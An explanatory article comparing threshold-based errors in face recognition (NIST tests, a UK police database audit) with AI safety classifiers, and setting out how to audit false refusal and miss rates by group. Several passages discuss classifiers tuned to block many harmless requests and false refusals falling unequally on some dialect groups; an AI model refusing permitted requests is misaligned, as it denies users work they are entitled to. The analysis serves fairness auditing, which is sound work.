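# Unequal error rates under a single threshold, in face recognition and in AI safety classifiers

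## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Face-recognition systems and AI safety classifiers both make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. A face-recognition system scores how alike the faces in two photographs are. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens what people ask an AI system and what the system answers, and it scores how likely each text is to be harmful. The threshold is the score at which the system acts, by declaring a match or blocking the request.

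Operators usually set one threshold for everyone, using data pooled across groups. In face recognition, this has led to false match rates that often differ between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in tests for the US government, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A safety classifier with a single threshold could likewise make errors at different rates for different dialects, languages or occupations.

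### How a face becomes a match

A face-recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two such lists and produces a similarity score on a scale the vendor chooses. The pair passes if its score is above a threshold, so a score is meaningful only relative to that threshold. *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) gives an example with a threshold of −0.5298. One pair of photographs of the same person scored −0.1596 and passed, while another same-person pair scored −0.6307 and failed.

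The simplest use is one-to-one verification, which checks whether someone is the person they claim to be. A phone compares the face in front of it with the face its owner enrolled, and an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Two things can go wrong:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly declares a match.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of one person that the system wrongly declares different.

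The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that are accepted, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that are rejected, so neither depends on how common impostors are. At some doors hardly any impostors turn up, so people notice only the false non-matches.

Testers usually choose a threshold by first deciding what false match rate (FMR) they will accept. They then compare many pairs of different people and set the threshold at the score that only that share of pairs reaches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of these algorithms, works this way. Its *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results, reports each algorithm's false match figures at a single threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 30 false matches per million comparisons. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority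 of real systems also use one fixed threshold and do not adjust it for the camera, the lighting or the person's demographic group.

One-to-many identification is a search: does this face match anyone in a database? Here the figure to watch is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a candidate. Most algorithms carry out a search as N separate one-to-one comparisons, where N is the number of people in the database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. The search comes back empty only if all N scores stay below the threshold, so, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out,

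FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Put in an FMR of 0.00003, which sounds tiny. With 1,000 people in the database the FPIR is about 3%. With 10,000 it is 26%, and with 100,000 it is 95%. A threshold that suits a phone can therefore be useless for a search. (The formula does not fit every product. A significant minority of algorithms search in some other way, and some of them hold the FPIR steady however large the database grows.)

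In the kind of search that Grother and colleagues call investigation, the operator sets the threshold to zero and the system returns a fixed number of similar faces, say 50, for a human to review. The FPIR is then 100% by construction, and the human must judge whether any of the faces is a match.

### How a request becomes a refusal

A safety classifier commonly gets its score from a language model trained to give a one-word verdict. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard model of this kind, whose first word of output is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it settles on a word, the model computes a raw number for each; call them s and u. The score is

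score = eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ)

and always lies between 0 and 1. If u is 1.2 and s is 0.8, for instance, the score is 0.60. Wang and Li offer ready-made thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The first two would flag this text and the third would let it through, although the text and the model are the same in each case.

Other classifiers give several scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes one with a separate score for each of 13 kinds of harmful content. In its worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that cut-offs based on the scores may need recalibrating when the underlying model changes.

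A score between 0 and 1 is a calibrated probability only if it roughly matches the proportion of items with that score that are harmful. For example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 must be harmful. The formula above does not guarantee this.

Working systems often use a slightly more complicated rule. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the answer is generated. A single threshold would be triggered by every isolated spike in those scores, while a rule that required a long run of high scores could never catch a short harmful answer. The guard therefore combines a two-token rule with a higher threshold for a single token. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, can refuse a request, allow it, or send it for review when the model is too unsure how to classify it.

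A safety classifier blocks a request, or reroutes it to a different model, when the request's score is above the refusal threshold. For example, when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the request goes to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. Again there are two kinds of error. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through.

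Some refusals come from the main model itself, which developers also train to decline dangerous requests, rather than from a separate classifier. Such a model writes a refusal much as it writes any other text, and it normally produces no separate score to compare with a threshold. It still makes both kinds of error. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting refusals, notes that a more cautious model may refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes one way to add a score, which is to train the model to put a special token before every refusal. The probability of that token serves as the score, and a developer can set a threshold on it without retraining the model. Without a method like this, the comparison with face recognition fits separate classifiers much better than it fits refusals trained into a model.

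### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but in practice the two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold lets through the requests that score between the old threshold and the new one. Some of these are harmless, so the false refusal rate falls, and others are harmful, so the miss rate rises. Lowering the threshold does the opposite, so no change to the threshold reduces both error rates.

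Lowering the false match rate (FMR) can sharply raise the false non-match rate (FNMR). De Freitas Pereira and Marcel illustrated this with a synthetic face-recognition system. With the threshold set for a target FMR of one in a thousand, its FNMR was 0.3%. At a target of one in a million, the system rejected nearly half of all genuine pairs.

Operators of safety classifiers make the same trade-off, sometimes openly. The Bangla guard refuses at an unsafe score of 0.43 in its authors' experiments, with a second setting of 0.35 for anyone who wants to catch more harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic deliberately sets them to flag requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that the classifiers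 would block many more harmless requests.

Reducing both kinds of error requires a classifier that pushes the scores of harmful and harmless items further apart. Separation is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

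Developers of safety classifiers set thresholds in much the same way as face-recognition testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated their classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their finished system, which had a somewhat different design, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These percentages are shares of all traffic, including harmful requests, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false refusal rate cannot be much higher. The finished system's rate is very low, but it is an average over all users.

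### Who each error hurts

The term "false positive" can be misleading here, because a positive result helps someone unlocking a phone but counts against someone in a police search. Matching the errors by who they harm is safer.

| Setting | What happens at or above the threshold | Error that falls on a harmless person | Error that lets a harmful one through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone lock or border gate | The person gets in | False non-match: the rightful user has to try again or wait | False match: an impostor gets in |
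| Police search with a threshold | The system returns a candidate | False match: an innocent person comes under suspicion | The search fails to find a wanted person who is in the database |
| Safety classifier | The system blocks or reroutes the request | False refusal: a harmless user gets no answer, or a weaker model's answer | Miss: the AI system answers a harmful request |

A false match at a phone lock or border gate is a security failure, and corresponds to a safety classifier missing a harmful request. In a police search, a false match corresponds to a false refusal. Patrick Grother, the 2019 tests' lead author, told NIST that a false negative in a one-to-one check "might be merely an inconvenience", since a second attempt usually fixes it. But a false match in a search can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

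Of these uses, one-to-many search is the most like a safety classifier, especially the kind that Grother and colleagues call negative identification, where the operator presumes that the people it checks are not on the list. Their example is a casino that checks its visitors against a database of banned gamblers. Anthropic likewise runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, and nearly everyone it checks has done nothing wrong. In both cases, a false alarm harms the person being checked, whether that is the casino visitor or the user who typed the request. (In a search of mugshots for an unknown suspect, it harms the innocent person whose photo is in the database.) The people whom the system is meant to stop also have a reason to evade it, the gambler with a poor-quality image and the attacker with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards.

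The face-recognition counterpart of a false refusal rate is therefore the false match rate in searches, or the false positive identification rate (FPIR) that results from it. Failures to unlock a phone are much less relevant to a classifier that screens everyone.

### An invented example with two groups

A group here can be defined by demographics, dialect, language or occupation. Suppose a safety classifier serves two groups, with group A sending 90% of the harmless traffic and group B sending 10%. The classifier's scores run on an open-ended scale, not from 0 to 1. For harmless requests from group A, the scores are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For group B, the curve has the same shape but its mean is 0.5, perhaps because B's ordinary vocabulary slightly more closely resembles that of harmful requests. Harmful requests average 4 for group A and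 4.5 for group B, with the same spread.

In a score shift, one group's scores are higher than another's for the same content. The shift does harm only when it moves people's scores across a threshold.

The operator wants a false refusal rate of 1%, pools all the harmless traffic, and finds that a threshold of 2.41 delivers it. For group A the threshold lies 2.41 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 0.8% of harmless requests score that high. For group B it lies only 1.91 above, and 2.8% do. The pooled rate is the average of the two, weighted by traffic:

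0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 2.8% = 1.0%

The operator has met the 1% target exactly, but a harmless user in group B is three and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, the classifier blocks about 1,000, and about 280 of those come from group B, which sends a tenth of the traffic. The pooled rate does not show this difference, because it would also be 1% if both groups had rates of 1%, or if A had 0.1% and B had 9.1%. A smaller group is even easier to overlook. If B sent only 1% of the traffic, the threshold for a pooled rate of 1% would drop to about 2.34, and B's false refusal rate would rise to 3.3%.

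On the harmful side the shift works the other way. The classifier misses 5.6% of group A's harmful requests and only 1.8% of group B's. Moving the threshold changes all four rates at once:

| Threshold | Pooled false refusal rate | False refusal rate, A | False refusal rate, B | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 2.41 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
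| 3.00 | 0.18% | 0.135% | 0.62% | 15.9% | 6.7% |

A more lenient threshold flags fewer harmless users in both groups, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks in percentage points. But the ratio of those rates grows, from 2.9 at a threshold of 2.00 to 4.6 at 3.00. A very low pooled rate therefore doesn't mean that the groups are treated alike.

The AUC would not reveal the problem either. It is 0.998 within each group, since the harmful and harmless means lie 4 apart in both, and it is still 0.997 overall with the same mix of groups among the harmful requests. Published figures for safety classifiers can also fail to show unequal error rates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one threshold-free accuracy figure, related to the AUC, for each of the 13 categories, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual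 content. It gives no false refusal rate for any group of users.

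## What happened when face recognition used one threshold

### NIST's tests in 2019

Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differ tenfold to more than a hundredfold between groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, most of them companies, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. The first three mostly met official photo standards, but the border pictures did not, because travellers pass through quickly and the setting is hard to control.

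The mugshots were labeled with each person's race. For the other collections, NIST knew only the country of birth, so it limited itself to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for race. It tested each algorithm as submitted and compared the groups at a fixed threshold. Most academic studies had instead compared groups' false non-match rates at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false match rates.

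In the immigration portraits, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates differed between countries by up to a factor of 100. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Sex mattered less than race, but women's rates were two to five times as high as men's. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

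False non-match rates varied much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of 3, and no group had the highest rate in every dataset. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people the lowest, though Grother and colleagues warn that this pattern may reflect the number of years between the two photographs. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest rates. The rates varied more between algorithms than between groups, with some algorithms below 0.5% and others above 10%.

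News reports about biased face recognition have often cited studies of a different kind of software, which guesses a person's sex from a photograph and did poorly on Black women.

Grother and colleagues chose not to average their results over all the algorithms, comparing such an average to one of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. An operator normally runs one algorithm, so the researchers advised finding out how that one performs, preferably on the operator's own photographs.

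### How NIST measures the difference now

For its running table, last updated in March 2025, NIST calculates each algorithm's false match rate for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It uses the threshold that gives the algorithm 30 false matches per million overall.

The two people in each pair are of the same sex, age group and region. This makes the test much harder than comparing random strangers, since almost any algorithm can distinguish an old Polish man from a young Kenyan woman. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which matching the pairs by age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. Matching also makes the test more realistic, because an impostor with a borrowed passport probably got it from someone similar.

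The table lists the lowest and highest false match rates among the groups, the ratio between them, and several other measures of inequality. It also compares pairs of groups, such as East Africans with Eastern Europeans, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

A high ratio does more damage in a search than at a phone lock. Suppose the worst-off group has a false match rate of 0.0003, ten times the overall rate. At a phone lock, 3 impostors in 10,000 get in instead of 3 in 100,000, both tiny risks. But if the police search a database of 1,000 people from that group for somebody who is not in it, the formula for searches gives a 26% chance of a false candidate, compared with 3% at the overall rate. NIST warns that searches made up of one-to-one comparisons magnify the differences when both the database and the people searched for include the affected group.

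To measure false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality airport immigration photographs with good portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives 10 false matches per million overall. The poorer photographs matter because false non-matches and false matches have largely different causes.

### Why the two errors have different causes

False non-matches usually result from poor pictures. NIST's examples are a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera that photographs very tall or very short people at an angle because nobody has adjusted it for their height. Either problem can make false non-match rates differ between groups, even if the algorithm treats all faces alike.

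False matches occur even with flawless photographs. One group has more of them than another when photographs of two different people from that group get higher similarity scores, a shift like the one in the invented example.

NIST says that such a shift can arise when the images used to train the algorithm include too few people from a group. This is probably because an algorithm learns the features that best distinguish the faces in its training data. If few of those faces come from some part of the world, the algorithm is worse at distinguishing people from there, and it gives two strangers from there a higher score. The 2019 tests offer some support for this explanation. A number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces, which reverses the usual pattern. But NIST did not know what data the developers had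 used, and Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes.

Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, compared the scores that four algorithms gave to pairs of photographs. They used 53,231 mugshots of 10,350 African-American and 2,769 Caucasian people. Two of the algorithms were commercial products and two were neural networks, VGG and ResNet. All four gave higher scores to African-American pairs than to Caucasian pairs, both when the photographs showed different people and when they showed the same person. At a fixed threshold, African-Americans therefore had more false matches and fewer false non-matches than Caucasians.

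Both sets of scores had moved in the same direction, and for ResNet the authors checked whether the distance between them had changed as well. They measured how far the average same-person score lay above the average different-person score, in units of the scores' spread. The answer was 6.69 for African-Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. ResNet was thus about equally good at telling people apart in both groups, and a single threshold produced unequal errors because it cut the two groups' curves in different places. (The measure assumes bell curves, and ResNet's scores followed them only roughly.)

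At a fixed threshold, all four algorithms that Krishnapriya and colleagues tested had higher false match rates for African-American faces than for Caucasian faces. When the researchers compared the groups at equal false match rates, two algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and two did better on African-American faces. This comparison alone could suggest that there was no consistent bias.

The images used to train ResNet contained, by the authors' estimate, five or six Caucasians for every African-American, yet ResNet told African-American faces apart just as well as Caucasian ones. The imbalance may still have helped to shift the scores.

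Image quality also differed between the groups. An automated check found that 57% of the Caucasian photographs met the international standard for travel documents, compared with 48% of the African-American ones, and brightness seemed to be a particular problem. When the researchers kept only the photographs that passed, fewer same-person pairs in both groups had very low scores. But the difference in quality did not explain the shift between the groups. Better cameras and lighting can therefore reduce false non-matches, but an operator with a false match problem needs a different algorithm or a different threshold.

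### The test of the UK Police National Database

British police have had this problem with the Police National Database, which forces across the UK can use to search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), typically with an image from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. An algorithm from Cognitec returns the faces that look most similar to the one in the image.

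The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test this algorithm, and *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. They built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups, which were Asian, Black and white women and Asian, Black and white men. Then they ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

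With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates when the person searched for is not in the database, so the testers tried five thresholds. The first seven rows below give the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and the last gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
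|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Person found (everyone) | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

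At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, but the rate ranged from almost zero for white volunteers to nearly 10% for Black women. The combined rate for Black volunteers is also misleading, because the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

The table shows the same pattern as the invented example. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the rates for Black and white volunteers shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, while the ratio grows from about 4 to more than 100.

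That last ratio is very imprecise. There were 168 white volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% means about one false result in roughly 1,600 searches, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Chance is still a poor explanation for the difference itself. The laboratory found highly significant differences between white volunteers and the other two ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men.

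At a threshold of 0.90, nobody had a false positive, but the groups differed in how often the search missed people who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Among Black men, it found 83%. If Black volunteers' scores had only been shifted upwards, they would have been easier to find than white volunteers at every threshold, so a shift cannot fully explain this algorithm's results.

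When a search wrongly returns someone's custody photograph, that person usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also calculated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate if the police searched for people in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. By its figures, Black women make up about 1% of arrests in the six groups but would be 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men make up 7% of arrests and would be 27% of the false top candidates, while white men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29%.

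Part of this imbalance comes from the test database, which held equal numbers from each group. With no threshold, Black women would still be 4% of the false candidates and white men 47%. The rest comes from the threshold, which removes false candidates from every group but far more of the white men. The laboratory adds that the mix of people the police search for can affect the list more than the algorithm's bias does.

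The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database and has a different make-up, and police images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. Because of these differences, the rates in actual use could be quite different from those in the table.

### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed what happened from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed its decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

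The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold lost few correct matches. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the overall FPIR from 2.7% to 0.2% and made the differences in FPIR too small to be statistically significant. The search still found the right person 97.4% of the time, down from 99.0%, and 92% of the time at 0.90. Yet the police lost three-quarters of their results when they raised the threshold.

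One probable reason is image quality. The volunteers' pictures were generally good, whereas a still from a CCTV camera may be dark or blurred. That lowers the score of a true match and can push it below the threshold, and the laboratory notes that operators may have to tune the threshold to the kind of image they use. The other probable reason is that many of the lost candidates were the wrong person. Either could explain the fall from 56% to 14%. How reasonable the reversal was depends largely on how many of the lost candidates were the actual suspect. If almost none were, the police gave up very little by raising the threshold, but if many were, they lost useful leads, and some victims of crime were harmed as a result.

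Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the two reporters which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office summary contains a clue. It reports that the police's setting returned the true match in over 99% of test searches. In the laboratory's figures, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences in false positives are large.

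### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office published the test in December 2025. Its summary said the algorithm was more likely "in a limited set of circumstances" to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, and gave two responses to the problem.

Its first answer was human review. The police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. According to the chiefs' council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

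The laboratory tested the algorithm without the operators, so it is hard to tell how much protection their review gives. Grother and colleagues cite research in which people were often poor at matching faces, varied a good deal in ability, and performed differently depending on their own sex and race and those of the faces they compared. Human review could therefore remove most of the false candidates and still leave a difference between groups. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this more to luck than to design.

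The other answer was a new algorithm, which the Home Office had bought and independent testers had already examined. The Home Office said the police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to try it in operation early in 2026.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

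### What changed in 2026

The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, as part of an inspection due to start by the end of March 2026. Meanwhile, the ICO was auditing individual forces. In August, the ICO urged the police to follow its recommendations, which included checking accuracy and taking steps against bias (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

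On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute that gives the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations when they use face recognition, and an independent oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In 2024, by contrast, the chiefs' council could raise the threshold and lower it again without the data protection regulator knowing that there was a bias to correct.

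Essex Police went further and stopped using its live face recognition system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The system, from the company Corsight, compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the last of the force's 77 listed deployments was in August 2025. In March 2026, the force published a report that combined three studies of the system. By then, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

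### Algorithms with no significant difference

Some algorithms do much better than Cognitec's. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found several search algorithms, including one from Idemia, with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and they named NEC's as the most accurate on many measures. In a study published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace on the same photographs of volunteers that it later used to test Cognitec's algorithm, and found no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. It reached the same conclusion about an Idemia algorithm in 2025.

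These results apply only to the algorithm and thresholds tested, and to photographs like those in the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm had no significant differences in false positives either, but at 0.80 it had very large ones. If the police later lower the threshold to get more leads, they can no longer rely on these results. A sample of 401 people is also too small to reveal modest differences, so "not significant" does not mean that two groups have equal rates.

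The same goes for anyone who buys a safety classifier because of a published test and then changes the refusal threshold. The police's reversal suggests that a correction that works only by moving a threshold may later be undone. For example, a company might raise its refusal threshold because users of some dialect get too many false refusals. The classifier will then miss more harmful requests, and the staff responsible for preventing misuse will have good reason to ask for the old threshold back. They would have less reason to ask if the classifier were better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

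## Measuring a safety classifier's errors group by group

To find out whether a refusal threshold treats groups alike, an auditor has to run the classifier on requests whose right answer is already known and count the errors in each group separately, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the police's face recognition algorithm. Choosing the requests is harder than counting the errors, and so is telling whether a difference between groups is real or due to chance.

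### The audit step by step

The auditor should first fix the threshold at the value used in service and apply it to every group. The test should also include any extra rules that operate alongside the threshold. Biometric researchers often don't fix a single threshold. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) lists a dozen well-known biometric studies, most of which summarise performance over the whole range of thresholds, usually without a margin of error. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) write in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that most papers on fairness in face recognition still give each group the threshold that suits it best, which hides differences between the groups.

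The auditor then chooses the groups, before seeing any results. The international standard for this kind of test in biometrics, ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), advises testers to record each person's group when they collect the samples, and not to infer it from the samples. If testers guess ethnicity from the width of a face in a photograph, a distorting lens can change both the guess and the match score, and so make the two seem related when they are not. The same problem arises with text if an auditor uses a program to pick out African American English by its vocabulary and the safety classifier reacts to the same words. The program will select the texts most likely to score high, and the audit will overstate the gap. The auditor can avoid this by asking the writers which dialect they speak.

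The test set needs both harmless and harmful requests from each group, with content that matches across groups. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, propose a protocol for moderation systems that would also suit a safety classifier. Native speakers write or check every item, and each harmful item has a harmless counterpart that shares as much of its wording as possible. For a chatbot, one pair might be a request for help picking the lock on one's own shed and the same request about a neighbour's shed. Speakers of each dialect or language would write their own version of both.

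Finally, the auditor reports the false refusal rate and the miss rate for every group, each with the number of items and an interval. Both rates are necessary, because a classifier that blocks nothing at all in some language has a perfect false refusal rate there. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still works when errors are few. If the classifier gets a share p of n items wrong, the 95% interval runs between

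[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 20 errors in 200 items, this gives a range of about 6.6% to 14.9%.

The standard also requires testers to write a plan before the test, stating which groups and error rates they will compare, how large a difference would matter, how many samples they need, and what risk they accept of reporting a false difference or missing a real one. They must also report any way the test differs from real use. ISO/IEC leaves it to regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

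### Summary measures

With two groups, the standard lets testers report either a difference or a ratio. False match rates of 1% and 3% are 2 percentage points apart, or differ by a factor of 3. With more groups, people usually want one number. Suppose a safety classifier has these error rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 15% | 10% |

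The common summary measures then come out as follows. All of them except the Fairness Discrepancy Rate use only the false refusal rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | 4 / 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 4 / 2.33 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 4 / 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 2 / (2 × 2.33) | 0.43 | 0 |
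| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 − (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10) | 0.935 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between pairs of groups divided by twice the mean rate. Here the differences are 1, 2 and 3 points, so their average is 2 points. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel introduced, is 1 minus a weighted sum of the largest differences between groups in each of the two kinds of error, weighted equally here.

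NIST publishes the first four measures for every algorithm in its running table. For three or more groups, ISO 19795-10 has the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The worst-to-best ratio depends heavily on the best group, and it is undefined if that group has no errors in the test. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so the ratio based on it is undefined too. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022), which described the drafting of the standard, listed error rates of zero as an unsolved problem.

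The Gini coefficient can be calculated when some groups have no errors, but it depends on how the tester defines the groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, for which the coefficient is 0.25. Merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, and the coefficient drops to 0. A vendor could choose groups that make a product look fairer.

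The Fairness Discrepancy Rate is the least suitable for safety classifiers, because it adds together errors of very different sizes. In the table above, C's false refusal rate is four times A's, yet this lowers the score by only 0.015, while the difference in miss rates lowers it by 0.05. Howard and colleagues calculated the measure for 126 face-recognition algorithms from NIST's 2019 tests. More than 95% of them scored between 0.9 and 1, and differences in false matches typically outweighed differences in false non-matches only when given at least 99% of the weight. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also tried the measure on a synthetic system they had deliberately made unfair. It scored 0.963, close to the perfect score of 1, at a threshold where one group's false non-match rate was 7.1% and another's was 0.1%.

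By late 2022, the standard's drafters had deprecated measures that combine both kinds of error, and the published version covers them only in a non-binding annex. An auditor of a safety classifier should likewise keep the two errors separate, and should report the worst-off group's error rate beside any summary, because a ratio of 4 can mean 4% against 1% or 0.04% against 0.01%. Measures of equality also don't show whether a classifier works well, since, as Howard and colleagues point out, a face-recognition algorithm that declares every pair different treats all groups alike.

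### Gaps that appear by chance

The measured gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is an obvious figure to report, but it is almost always larger than the true gap. Suppose a classifier's actual false refusal rate is exactly 10% in each of ten groups, and an auditor tests 100 harmless requests per group. Each measured rate will be off by a few points by chance, and the auditor subtracts the lowest of the ten from the highest. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and got an average gap of 9.2 percentage points, although the true gap was zero. With 400 requests per group, the average gap was still 4.6 points.

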